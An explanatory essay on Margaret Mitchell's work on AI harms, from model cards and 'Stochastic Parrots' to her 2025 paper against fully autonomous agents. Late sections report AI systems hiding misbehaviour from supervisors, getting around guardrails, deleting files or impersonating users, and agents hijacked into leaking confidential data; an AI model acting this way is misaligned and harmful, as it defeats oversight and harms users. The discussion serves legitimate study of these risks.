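# Margaret Mitchell's views on AI harms and autonomous agents since leaving Google

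## Mitchell's work at Google and her dismissal

Margaret Mitchell (born 1983) is an American computer scientist who studies how AI systems treat different groups of people. She founded Google's Ethical AI team in 2017 and led it, later together with Timnit Gebru, until Google fired her in February 2021. Later that year she joined Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She became known for insisting on the damage AI does now and for criticising talk of human extinction. Yet in February 2025 she was lead author of a paper arguing that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, partly because people could lose control of them. To judge whether she changed her mind or carried an old concern over to a new kind of system, one has to know what the old concern was. (She is not Melanie Mitchell, another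 AI researcher, who has argued publicly against claims of existential risk.)

### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell took a degree in linguistics at Reed College and a master's in computational linguistics at the University of Washington, then wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Aberdeen on how software can refer to objects in view. She joined Microsoft Research in 2013 and led the research behind Seeing AI, an app that narrates text and images for people with impaired sight. A user who cannot see a picture cannot check whether the app has described it correctly.

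Mitchell moved to Google in November 2016 and spent her first six months looking for ways to make the company's development methods more inclusive. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, the Ethical AI team began the next year, when two colleagues asked her to become their manager. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg that it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google was "feeling particularly magnanimous". The team's technical work included a training method that Mitchell and two co-authors published in 2018. It uses two models, a predictor that does the task and an adversary that infers from the predictor's output which group a person belongs to. Training rewards the predictor for being accurate while making the group harder for the adversary to infer.

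Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She was already known outside the field for research showing that some facial recognition products did poorly on people with darker skin. Late that year, she and Mitchell met Jeff Dean, a senior Google AI executive, and told him about an alleged harasser in the research group and about women in lower roles than less qualified men. Mitchell added that managers had left her out of meetings and email chains. Dean disputed both that Google systematically placed women in roles that were too low and that Mitchell's treatment had to do with her gender. Mitchell also said that a human resources representative, relaying colleagues' complaints, had called her unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional. Google said it found no evidence that anyone in that department used those words.

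The New Republic credits the team's work with contributing to several Google products, including a tool for reducing bias in machine-learning models, but some of the team's other efforts stalled. Mitchell wanted colleagues to call a technology "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition", because "facial analysis" was more accurate and regulators might soon act on facial recognition. She had to bring in people two levels higher before anyone took the point seriously. In 2020 Gebru wanted to study whether skin tone affected pedestrian detection at Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, but legal discussions and questions from Waymo delayed her for months.

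### Model cards

Mitchell's best-known work from these years is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) wrote that people choosing a trained model had no standard document explaining its purpose or which people it worked poorly for. They proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: basic details of the model, its intended use, the factors that might affect its performance (demographic groups, camera type, lighting), the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on intended use also lists uses to avoid, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys.

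Above all, Mitchell and her colleagues want developers to break down their results by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they describe a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job, which separate figures for women and for Black employees would not have shown.

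Their first worked example is a detector of smiling faces, which they tested on photographs of celebrities. Two of the error rates they report are

- the false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP), the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong;
- the false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), the share of real smiles that the detector misses.

Here FP counts false positives, TP true positives and FN false negatives. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, so the detector often reported smiles that were not there. Men overall had a higher false negative rate. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. A second card covers two versions of Perspective, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5 treated the terms more evenly, after its developers had worked on the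 bias.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card depends on the integrity of the person who fills it in. They doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards, so they also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing. They meant a card to accompany a model after a review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweigh its foreseeable risks. Much of the card also follows from a list of expected uses, so the method suits systems whose uses can be listed in advance.

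Developers adopted the format. OpenAI published a card for its language model GPT-3. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes 32,000 cards and includes an intervention study, which found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. But downloads measure attention, so they are poor evidence of whether a card has stopped anyone from misusing a model.

### Present harms and existential risk

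Model cards address present harms, which are damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or false information. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. A person can take both seriously, but they became rival priorities because they compete for the same researchers, money and political attention and seem to call for different work.

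People who put existential risk first argue that extinction would be irreversible, so even a modest probability of it could outweigh many smaller harms, and that waiting for evidence means acting too late. People who put present harms first reply that these harms have victims, data and available remedies, while the extinction scenarios depend on systems nobody has built. They also suspect that talk of a distant catastrophe suits companies, which can look responsible about the future while selling products that misjudge people today.

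One such case shaped Gebru's thinking. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, made more false predictions of reoffending for Black people than for white people (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis. Gebru wrote, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world." She was worried about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among the people building AI. Although Mitchell did not write this, it gives a fair idea of what the team focused on.

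### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

By 2020 the team had turned its attention to large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google's models grew from 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) with BERT in 2019 to 1.57 trillion with Switch-C in 2021. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether such models could be too big. Mitchell co-wrote the paper, whose first author, Emily Bender, is a linguist at the University of Washington.

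"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses the environmental effects of training large language models. An earlier study had estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary training because it includes an automated search through many model designs. A single training run of the basic BERT model was estimated to use about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper focuses less on total emissions than on who is harmed by them. The people most exposed to climate change, in the Maldives or Sudan for instance, are least likely to have a large model in their own language. The financial cost of training also shuts out researchers without large budgets.

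The next argument concerns training data and is clearly linked to model cards. Developers collected text from the web, assuming that a large enough sample would represent everyone. Bender and colleagues follow the text from writer to dataset and find that every step narrows the range of people represented. Access to the internet is uneven, and harassment drives some people off the big sites. GPT-2's developers gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. The developers of the dataset behind Switch-C threw out any page containing one of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which removes pornography but also pages that gay and transgender people write for one another. Nobody can check the result, because nobody documented it and it is now too large to document. Bender and colleagues call this "documentation debt" and argue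 that a project should budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget covers.

Models trained on such text pick up its biases. Other researchers had found that BERT linked phrases about disability with negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts. When people publish what a model writes, the bias spreads to readers and into the training data of later models.

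The paper is named for its argument that a language model learns from the form of text alone, with no access to what the writer meant. Bender and colleagues describe such a model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the missing meaning themselves, because people cannot help treating fluent language as someone's attempt to communicate. They may then trust words for which no one is accountable. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Arabic "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them" in Hebrew. Because the example involves a short phrase and a translation tool, it illustrates misplaced trust better than the effects of model size.

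The paper's most disputed claim is that no understanding takes place in these systems, and Mitchell was still defending the framing five years later in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). Much of the rest of the paper doesn't depend on that claim. Training costs, undocumented data, inherited bias and the lack of anyone answerable for what a model writes would be problems even if the model understood language.

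Bender and colleagues also considered the objection that larger models might improve speech recognition, and with it captions for deaf people. They answered that there were other ways to improve captions, and that if large models proved necessary, developers should look for safeguards such as watermarks on synthetic text. For new projects, they recommended a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its product has failed and works backwards to find the causes.

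Near its end, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" turns from language to imitation in general and warns that applications that aim to mimic humans believably bring a risk of extreme harms. Bender has credited the next sentence to Mitchell: "Work on synthetic human behavior is a bright line in ethical AI development". A bright line usually means a limit that nobody may cross, but the rest of the sentence is milder, saying that developers need to understand and model the effects of their work in order to block foreseeable harm. So in 2021 Mitchell and her co-authors were already calling for special restraint with a kind of system, not just with faulty products. The harms they list in their conclusion, however, are present ones, namely stereotyping, denigration, growth in extremism and wrongful arrest.

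### The two dismissals

In late November 2020, after the group had submitted the paper to a conference, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. According to Simonite, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, received a list of the paper's supposed flaws with instructions to read it to her but not send it. By Gebru's account, the criticisms included that the paper was too bleak and that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the pitfalls.

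Gebru offered to remove her name if Google disclosed who had reviewed the paper and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope, though she set no date. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices"; Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* quotes her telling colleagues to stop writing documents because it made no difference. On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

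Dean defended the decision, writing that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing bias in language models, and that the group had not allowed the usual time for internal approval. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce that deadline evenly, and the co-authors said they had shown the paper to others at the company. Close to 6,000 people, 2,700 of them Google employees, signed a letter supporting Gebru, according to Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*.

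Mitchell stayed on and criticised the company in public. She also wrote a script to search her corporate email account for notes and messages recording alleged discrimination. On 19 January 2021 Google began an investigation, and she lost access to its systems. The company told Kahn that its security software had locked the account automatically after detecting that it had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". Capacity Media's *Questions raised as Google fires ethical AI team founder* records that she set out her concerns online on 5 February, while she was locked out. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?*, she attributed Gebru's firing to the same lack of foresight that she saw at the core of modern technology.

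Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, after a lockout that lasted five weeks according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), or 31 days counting from 19 January. In a statement to Axios, reported in *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, the company cited multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell wrote that firing Gebru had set off "a domino effect of trauma" for the team, and that the company was now punishing them for it. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that she had already published a document blaming racism and sexism for Gebru's exit, and that after the lockout her union voiced concern about retaliation.

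Mitchell acknowledged the automated search. Google also accused her of copying files and sharing them outside the company. Its statements described the kinds of material but did not identify particular documents. Both accounts can be true, because a search for evidence of discrimination may well break a security policy, and a company may enforce a genuine policy more readily against a critic. On the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's departure.

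The paper appeared at the conference in March. According to its acknowledgements, it had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names at their employer's demand. The first page lists four names, the last of which is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether".

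## Present harms and warnings of extinction, 2021–2024

### The move to Hugging Face

After Google fired her, Mitchell had no salary or severance pay, and she took consulting work while talking to other large companies. She told Tech Brew, in *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021), that she had become fairly expert at retrofitting ethics into companies that had not been built on it, and now wanted to join one that had. In August 2021 she agreed to join Hugging Face, a company of about 50 employees, and was due to start in October. More than 5,000 organisations, including Google, used its platform, and about a quarter of its 20,000 projects already had model cards, according to Bloomberg. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, said he did not want a separate ethics team that colleagues would consult "once in a while".

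Her first tasks were to build tools that check datasets for bias and to lead data governance for BigScience, a project in which universities and other organisations were developing a large language model with more attention to ethics. Mitchell began this work within a year of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which she had co-written, and saw no contradiction between the two. She told Tech Brew that she wanted to slow technology down and regulate it but not stop it, and called herself "very tech-positive". Her five-year goal was to give people a way to object when developers train a model on their writing.

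In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) recalled that at Hugging Face she was "permitted" for the first time to study how AI connects to policy. By the time she testified, she had advised members of both houses of Congress.

Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, depends on people sharing models, which is relevant when she discusses other people's commercial motives. In 2023 TIME asked her whether open models give too much power to malicious people. She agreed that such people can misuse them but was not sure the models do net harm, because spreading harmful material widely requires a platform, which can block it. That reasoning works better for fake pictures than for, say, instructions for making a weapon, which can do harm even if only one person reads them.

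### Measuring bias in generated images

Hugging Face also let her continue measuring present harms. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied systems that generate pictures from written prompts. A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so it has no true gender or ethnicity for researchers to count. The team therefore used two sets of prompts, one naming a gender and an ethnicity and the other naming a profession, and compared the results to see which identities the pictures for each profession most resembled.

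Mitchell and her colleagues generated more than 96,000 images with DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. All three systems over-represented whiteness and masculinity, and DALL-E 2 produced the least varied images. The results also tracked the make-up of American occupations, so how unfair they look depends partly on whether a picture of a chief executive should reflect today's workforce.

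Those systems dated from 2022. *BiasIG* (2026), which tested eight image models, found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but still did badly on racial diversity. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of bias, and researchers can check whether they have. They can do neither with the risk of extinction, which is part of why Mitchell distrusted warnings about it.

### LaMDA and claims of sentience

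In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. On 17 June the newspaper published *We Warned Google*, a response by Gebru and Mitchell (2022). They were not surprised, because they had warned in 2020 that people would see a mind behind fluent text.

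Gebru and Mitchell argued that excitement about conscious machines distracts people from real problems. As an example, they cited a test in which researchers had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions involved violence. They also blamed industry leaders for encouraging the confusion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, had dismissed Lemoine's claim, yet in The Economist he had described LaMDA as an "artificial cerebral cortex".

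Gebru and Mitchell saw "profit motives" in such language. Many AI companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the two described as an imagined system that could do any human task without tiring or being paid. They wrote that nobody had shown it was feasible, "never mind a net good". They also argued that if people think a product is sentient, they will blame it for what it does, when the responsibility lies with the company that made it.

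The Lemoine affair is an awkward example of a company profiting from belief in machine minds, since Google denied Lemoine's claim and suspended him. The argument fits the executives' looser talk about brains and reasoning much better. It is also an argument about sentience, and whether a machine is sentient doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

### The pause letter

Extinction became the subject nine months later, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 in an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the letter on whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and risk "loss of control of our civilization". By the end of the month,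 more than 1,800 people had signed, including Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. On 31 March Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", which steered discussion towards "imagined" digital minds (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). The statement's summary attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations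 deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

They also objected to the institute's philosophy. In a passage of their reply quoted by Axbom (2023), they called the institute a "longtermist organization". Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do. The four associated it with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed.

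Mitchell also commented on her own behalf in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said nobody had made clear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. In her view, the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted priorities and a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. She added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

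Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people means only that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. That defence is normally fair but is weak here, because the sentence was about systems with human-competitive intelligence and the cited paper argues that language models understand nothing. Tegmark made a stronger point when he said that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The letter also raised the danger of machines flooding the internet with propaganda, so its organisers had not ignored present harms altogether.

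On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Mitchell's name is not among the several hundred displayed on the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) page as it stood the next day, although the page had a button for showing more names. Not signing would be consistent with her comments on the pause letter, but it would not mean that she thought extinction impossible.

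### Do the warnings distract?

Mitchell complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. This is partly a factual claim, and she gave no measurements to support it. The people she was criticising denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. The Center for AI Safety, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), called it "crucial" to address the harms that people already feel. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had told Reuters in defence of the pause letter that it is sensible to consider events that are unlikely but would be devastating.

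The best evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms came later. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more anyway. This counts against the idea that worrying about one danger makes the public worry less about another. But Mitchell also complained about priorities, and she may still be right that money, researchers or legislators' time went to one problem at the expense of the other, since these experiments can't settle that.

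Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, shared both concerns. Like Mitchell, she objected to the pause letter's use of her own research. She had argued in that research that present-day AI could already affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Two months later she signed the extinction statement.

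The complaint that extinction talk serves the companies building AI is harder to attribute to Mitchell in those exact words. In 2022 she and Gebru had written about profit motives behind claims of intelligence, and in 2023 she had told Reuters that the letter's narrative helped the institute's supporters. Perrigo's short profile for TIME, *Margaret Mitchell*, placed her in a camp that believes talk of AI ending the world "actually (if perversely) helps the companies promoting it". The reasoning is that warnings of extinction make AI sound very powerful, which helps the executives who signed the statement sell their products.

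Many of the signatories, however, were professors with nothing to sell. A critic could answer that professors give up little by signing, whereas dealing with present harms might mean changing their own research. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave a better reply when she and Mitchell testified at the same Senate hearing in September 2024. Toner said that outsiders often treat human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while several top companies are building it "as an entirely serious goal" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). She added that many of the people working there believe success could, at worst, lead to human extinction. If she was right, the warnings were sincere even where they were also good for business, and a self-interested warning can still be true. Someone could make the same complaint about Mitchell, whose employer might suffer from strict limits on sharing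 powerful models, and we would learn just as little from it about whether she was right.

Mitchell's objection to treating the existence of machine minds as settled is partly about language. She told TIME that people exploit the two meanings of "learn" to pretend that machines learn as humans do. In her testimony, she compared a model fitting its training data to dough fitting a mould. People who talk of "nonhuman minds" assume that training can produce something more than this.

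People who worry about extinction can accept nearly all of that, because their case rests on what systems can do, whether or not they have minds. They can also point to how fast abilities were changing. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI over its preparations for more advanced systems, told the same hearing that the company's newest system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. That change made "imagined" a riskier word in 2024 than in March 2023, though it does not prove that anyone will build AGI. Toner advised preparing because nobody knew how much time there was.

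Mitchell and her co-authors were most persuasive about responsibility. The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" names no company or executive, which makes the danger sound like a natural hazard. Yet people can warn of catastrophe and still say who would be to blame. The pause letter said that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide whether to take such risks, and Saunders told senators that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself. The criticism therefore applies to how some people phrase the warning and gives no reason to doubt the risk.

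### Foreseeable uses and the Gemini essay

Mitchell assigned responsibility by asking what developers could have foreseen. In *The Pillars of a Rights-Based Approach to AI Development*, Mitchell (2023) proposed that regulators require developers to document how they have met goals for protecting people's rights, from development through deployment.

In February 2024 Google released image generation in its Gemini system. Users found it hard to get pictures of white people, and some requests produced images of racially diverse Nazis. Critics blamed AI ethics. In an essay that TIME published on 29 February, Mitchell replied that Google had failed to apply the lessons of AI ethics correctly. The developers had evidently foreseen that a model might show too many white people, a fault that *Stable Bias* had measured a year earlier, and had probably added a component that produced darker skin tones.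 But they had not distinguished requests where users may welcome variety, such as a picture of a doctor, from those that call for historical accuracy, such as a picture of German soldiers in 1943.

She recommended a chart for finding such problems in advance. Its columns list the people who use a system and the people it affects, each split into intended and unintended groups. Its rows list contexts of use, which may be intended, unintended or out of scope (where the system will not work). Developers fill in every cell before release. For Gemini, one cell would have contained a legitimate request for a historical scene.

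Mitchell guessed that Google employed people who could have spotted this but gave them less power than its engineers. She was writing from outside, three years after the company had fired her, and had an obvious grievance. Her technical diagnosis is stronger, because anyone could see from the pictures that the system was applying one rule to very different requests. The essay does not mention extinction, but its main idea, that developers should work out what may go wrong before anyone gets hurt, is also the main idea of people who worry about catastrophe.

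### How far she went

Before the Senate hearing on 17 September 2024, Mitchell had called AGI unproven and the pause letter's assumptions questionable, and had put present harms first, but she had not called extinction impossible in any of these statements. In her written testimony for the hearing, she went further and treated "world-wide existential harm" as something a model could cause, "such as by activating weapons while generating deceptive explanations that it has not". She acknowledged that people disagree over whether to put current harms or existential risk first, but added, "I believe the solutions are largely the same."

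Her reason was that both kinds of harm can be traced to training data. A model trained on pictures of children will probably be able to generate them, and one trained on deception about weapons is more likely to deceive people about weapons. So she wanted researchers to test, under controlled conditions, which data produce which behaviour, and to repeat the tests as they make a model larger. Developers could then predict what a system would do and leave out data unsuited to its purpose.

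Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers, and Toner said her proposals would help both with harms people already see and with far more powerful systems. Saunders, though, described a problem that choosing better data might not solve. Human supervisors reward a model when it appears to be doing the right thing, and a capable enough system could find new ways to manipulate them or to hide its misbehaviour until after release. A model might learn to do this from the rewards, even if its training data contained no examples. Mitchell noted that researchers disagree about whether models can produce behaviour with no counterpart in their data, and her claim that the solutions are largely the same depends a good deal on the answer.

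Her testimony covered more than data. She told senators that due diligence could help determine "whether a technology should be released or developed at all". She also suggested policy on weapons and violence, children, intimate material made without people's consent, and "systems that can take actions in the real world".

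## The 2025 argument against fully autonomous agents

On 4 February 2025, less than five months after her Senate testimony, Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025). They argue that the more control people give an AI agent, the more ways it can harm them. They think developers should not build systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such systems could override human control altogether.

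### The definition and the five levels

In late 2024, companies began selling "AI agents", a term they used for anything from a program that answers one prompt to a customer-service system that works through many steps. Mitchell and colleagues define agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A plan is context-specific if the system makes it for the situation at hand instead of following a fixed script. An environment is non-deterministic if the same action can have different results, as on a website where prices keep changing.

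Mitchell and her co-authors do not attribute agency in the philosophical sense to AI agents, since that usually involves beliefs, desires and acting for reasons. Nobody has shown that software has such mental states, so they rank systems by autonomy instead. Mitchell could therefore warn about what a machine might do without accepting the pause letter's talk of "nonhuman minds", which she had objected to.

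They adapted their five-level scale from a December 2024 blog post introducing smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents. The travel example in the last column is not theirs.

| Agent level | What the model decides | Who is in control | Booking a work trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | People | The model summarizes a list of flights, and the program displays the summary. |
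| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | People decide how functions work; the system decides when they run | The model sends the request to the flight search or the train search. |
| Tool call | How a function runs | People decide what functions run; the system decides how | The model fills in the airports and dates for a search. |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with what | People decide what functions exist; the system decides which to use, when and how | The model books a flight, finds the hotel full and tries others until it judges the trip complete. |
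| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system | No function covers a small airline, so the model writes a program that operates the airline's website, and runs it. |

The lowest level of the scale, a simple processor, doesn't meet the paper's own definition of an agent because it plans nothing. The lines between neighbouring levels are also unclear. For a tool call, people choose the tool in the table, but the model chooses both the tool and the details in the sample code. The important step is the last one, where people no longer decide even which functions exist. Mitchell and colleagues call systems that leave people some control semi-autonomous, and think they have a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones.

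### Fourteen values

To assess the stakes at each level of autonomy, Mitchell and her co-authors collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and identified recurring benefits and harms. They grouped these under 14 values: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. They then considered how greater autonomy affects each value. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level. Others grow with autonomy, and in some cases autonomy also brings benefits that may offset the risks. These categories can overlap, because an agent inherits factual errors from its language model and can do more damage with them as it gains control.

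All of this is qualitative judgement, as Mitchell and colleagues did not run agents at different levels of autonomy and count what went wrong. Their ratings are also sometimes inconsistent. On equity, the main text says that more autonomy could help or hurt, while the appendix says that a fully autonomous system "creates and amplifies biases without possibility of detection or correction". The paper gives no evidence for such an absolute claim.

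Mitchell and her co-authors worry most about safety, because safety failures can kill people and can also lead to failures of privacy and security. Robots can make people safer by taking over dangerous jobs such as defusing bombs. But an agent's actions may each be safe and still do harm in combination, and an agent may devise a process that gets around a guardrail. An agent that uses a computer through the screen, as a person does, can delete files, impersonate its user or spend the user's money without setting off any warning.

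Their discussion of security shows most clearly why they oppose agents that can write new code. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, stop it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes new code may open a breach that no developer foresaw. This can lead to harm even if the agent has no harmful goal. In an attack known as hijacking, an outsider instructs the agent to send out confidential information, then uses it to damage the user's reputation or find more victims.

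Agents also put privacy at risk because they need personal information to do their tasks. An agent that books trips has to know where its user is going and perhaps whom they are meeting, so people give it access to their calendar and contacts. A single breach of that agent then exposes much more than a breach of any one account would.

In the writing on agents they reviewed, Mitchell and her colleagues found little claim that agents improve trust, only calls for developers to make them trustworthy. They add that people are more likely to believe a wrong answer from a system that is usually right. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had made a similar point about fluent text. Unlike text, which a reader can think about before doing anything, an agent may already have acted.

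Assistiveness has both benefits and risks. An agent could help a blind person on a busy staircase, an example that recalls Mitchell's work on Seeing AI, and it can offer more help as it needs less guidance. It could also put people out of work or make them over-reliant. The paper even finds a benefit in simulating human behaviour, which Mitchell had called a "bright line" in 2021, because researchers could use simulations in place of experiments that might harm real people.

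### Compounding errors, false alarms and AGI

Accuracy gives the clearest reason to worry about long chains of action. Mitchell and colleagues describe errors that cascade from one step to the next but put no figures on them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a trip takes 20 steps to book, that each step succeeds 95% of the time and that the steps fail independently of one another. The chance that all of them succeed is

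0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that looks dependable at every step would get the whole trip right only about 36% of the time. To succeed nine times in ten, it would need to be about 99.5% reliable per step. Real agents can do better by checking their work. If the agent caught and repaired half its errors, the chance of a correct trip would rise to about 60%. Checking each step has limits, though, because an agent that enters the wrong month at the start can do every later step perfectly and still book a useless trip.

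Mitchell and her colleagues briefly compare, in a parenthesis, the danger of safe actions combining badly to instrumental convergence and the paperclip maximizer, two ideas from the literature on existential risk. The philosopher Thorstad explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that power is an instrumentally convergent goal if agents with many different goals would find it useful and so pursue it. The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary machine that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else. The comparison is loose, since a series of safe actions can end badly without anything seeking power. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis makes it strong enough to support fears of AI disempowering humanity. If he is right, the paper's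 analogy is weaker, but its argument is largely unaffected because it doesn't depend on AI seeking power.

Their historical example is a nuclear false alarm. In 1980, they write, computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the mistake by cross-checking different warning systems. (The headline of the news article they cite refers to a 1979 scare.) This is a good reason to keep people in charge of irreversible decisions, but a poor one for singling out agents that write code. The warning computers did not write new code. They produced output for people to read, which would put them close to simple processors on the paper's scale. Connecting them directly to a launch system would have required only a router, the next level on that scale.

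Mitchell and colleagues also consider people who want full autonomy. If AGI would be fully autonomous, as some have argued, then attempts to build it conflict with the paper's position. They report hopes that AGI could help with climate change and hunger and bring economic gains, and they do not call for an end to research on it, provided that "humans should always maintain some level of control". However, they cite only two sources for the view that full autonomy is useful in itself, a 1996 robotics paper and a New York Times piece in which Alex Garland, director of *Ex Machina*, talks about AI, although they could have cited stronger proponents.

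### What the paper recommends

For a paper with such a strong title, the recommendations are mild. Mitchell and colleagues want

- developers and users to adopt clear levels of autonomy, so that people know what a system can do;
- technical and policy mechanisms that keep people in control, including reliable overrides and clear boundaries on what an agent may do;
- new methods for verifying that an agent stays within its limits and cannot override them.

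None of these is a ban, and the paper does not say who would enforce one. Later guidance covers much of the same ground. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* has a companion report whose ten principles for managing agents include human oversight, interruptibility and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. A developer can apply least privilege to a router as easily as to an agent that writes code, without first deciding the system's level of autonomy.

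Mitchell did not favour a general halt when she explained the paper elsewhere, either. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, the companion blog post on Hugging Face, accepts that the benefits of semi-autonomous agents may outweigh the risks, depending on how autonomous they are, what tasks they do and what kind of control people have. In *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, an interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, she said that "where we really need innovation right now is around guardrails", because security and privacy had not advanced along with agents.

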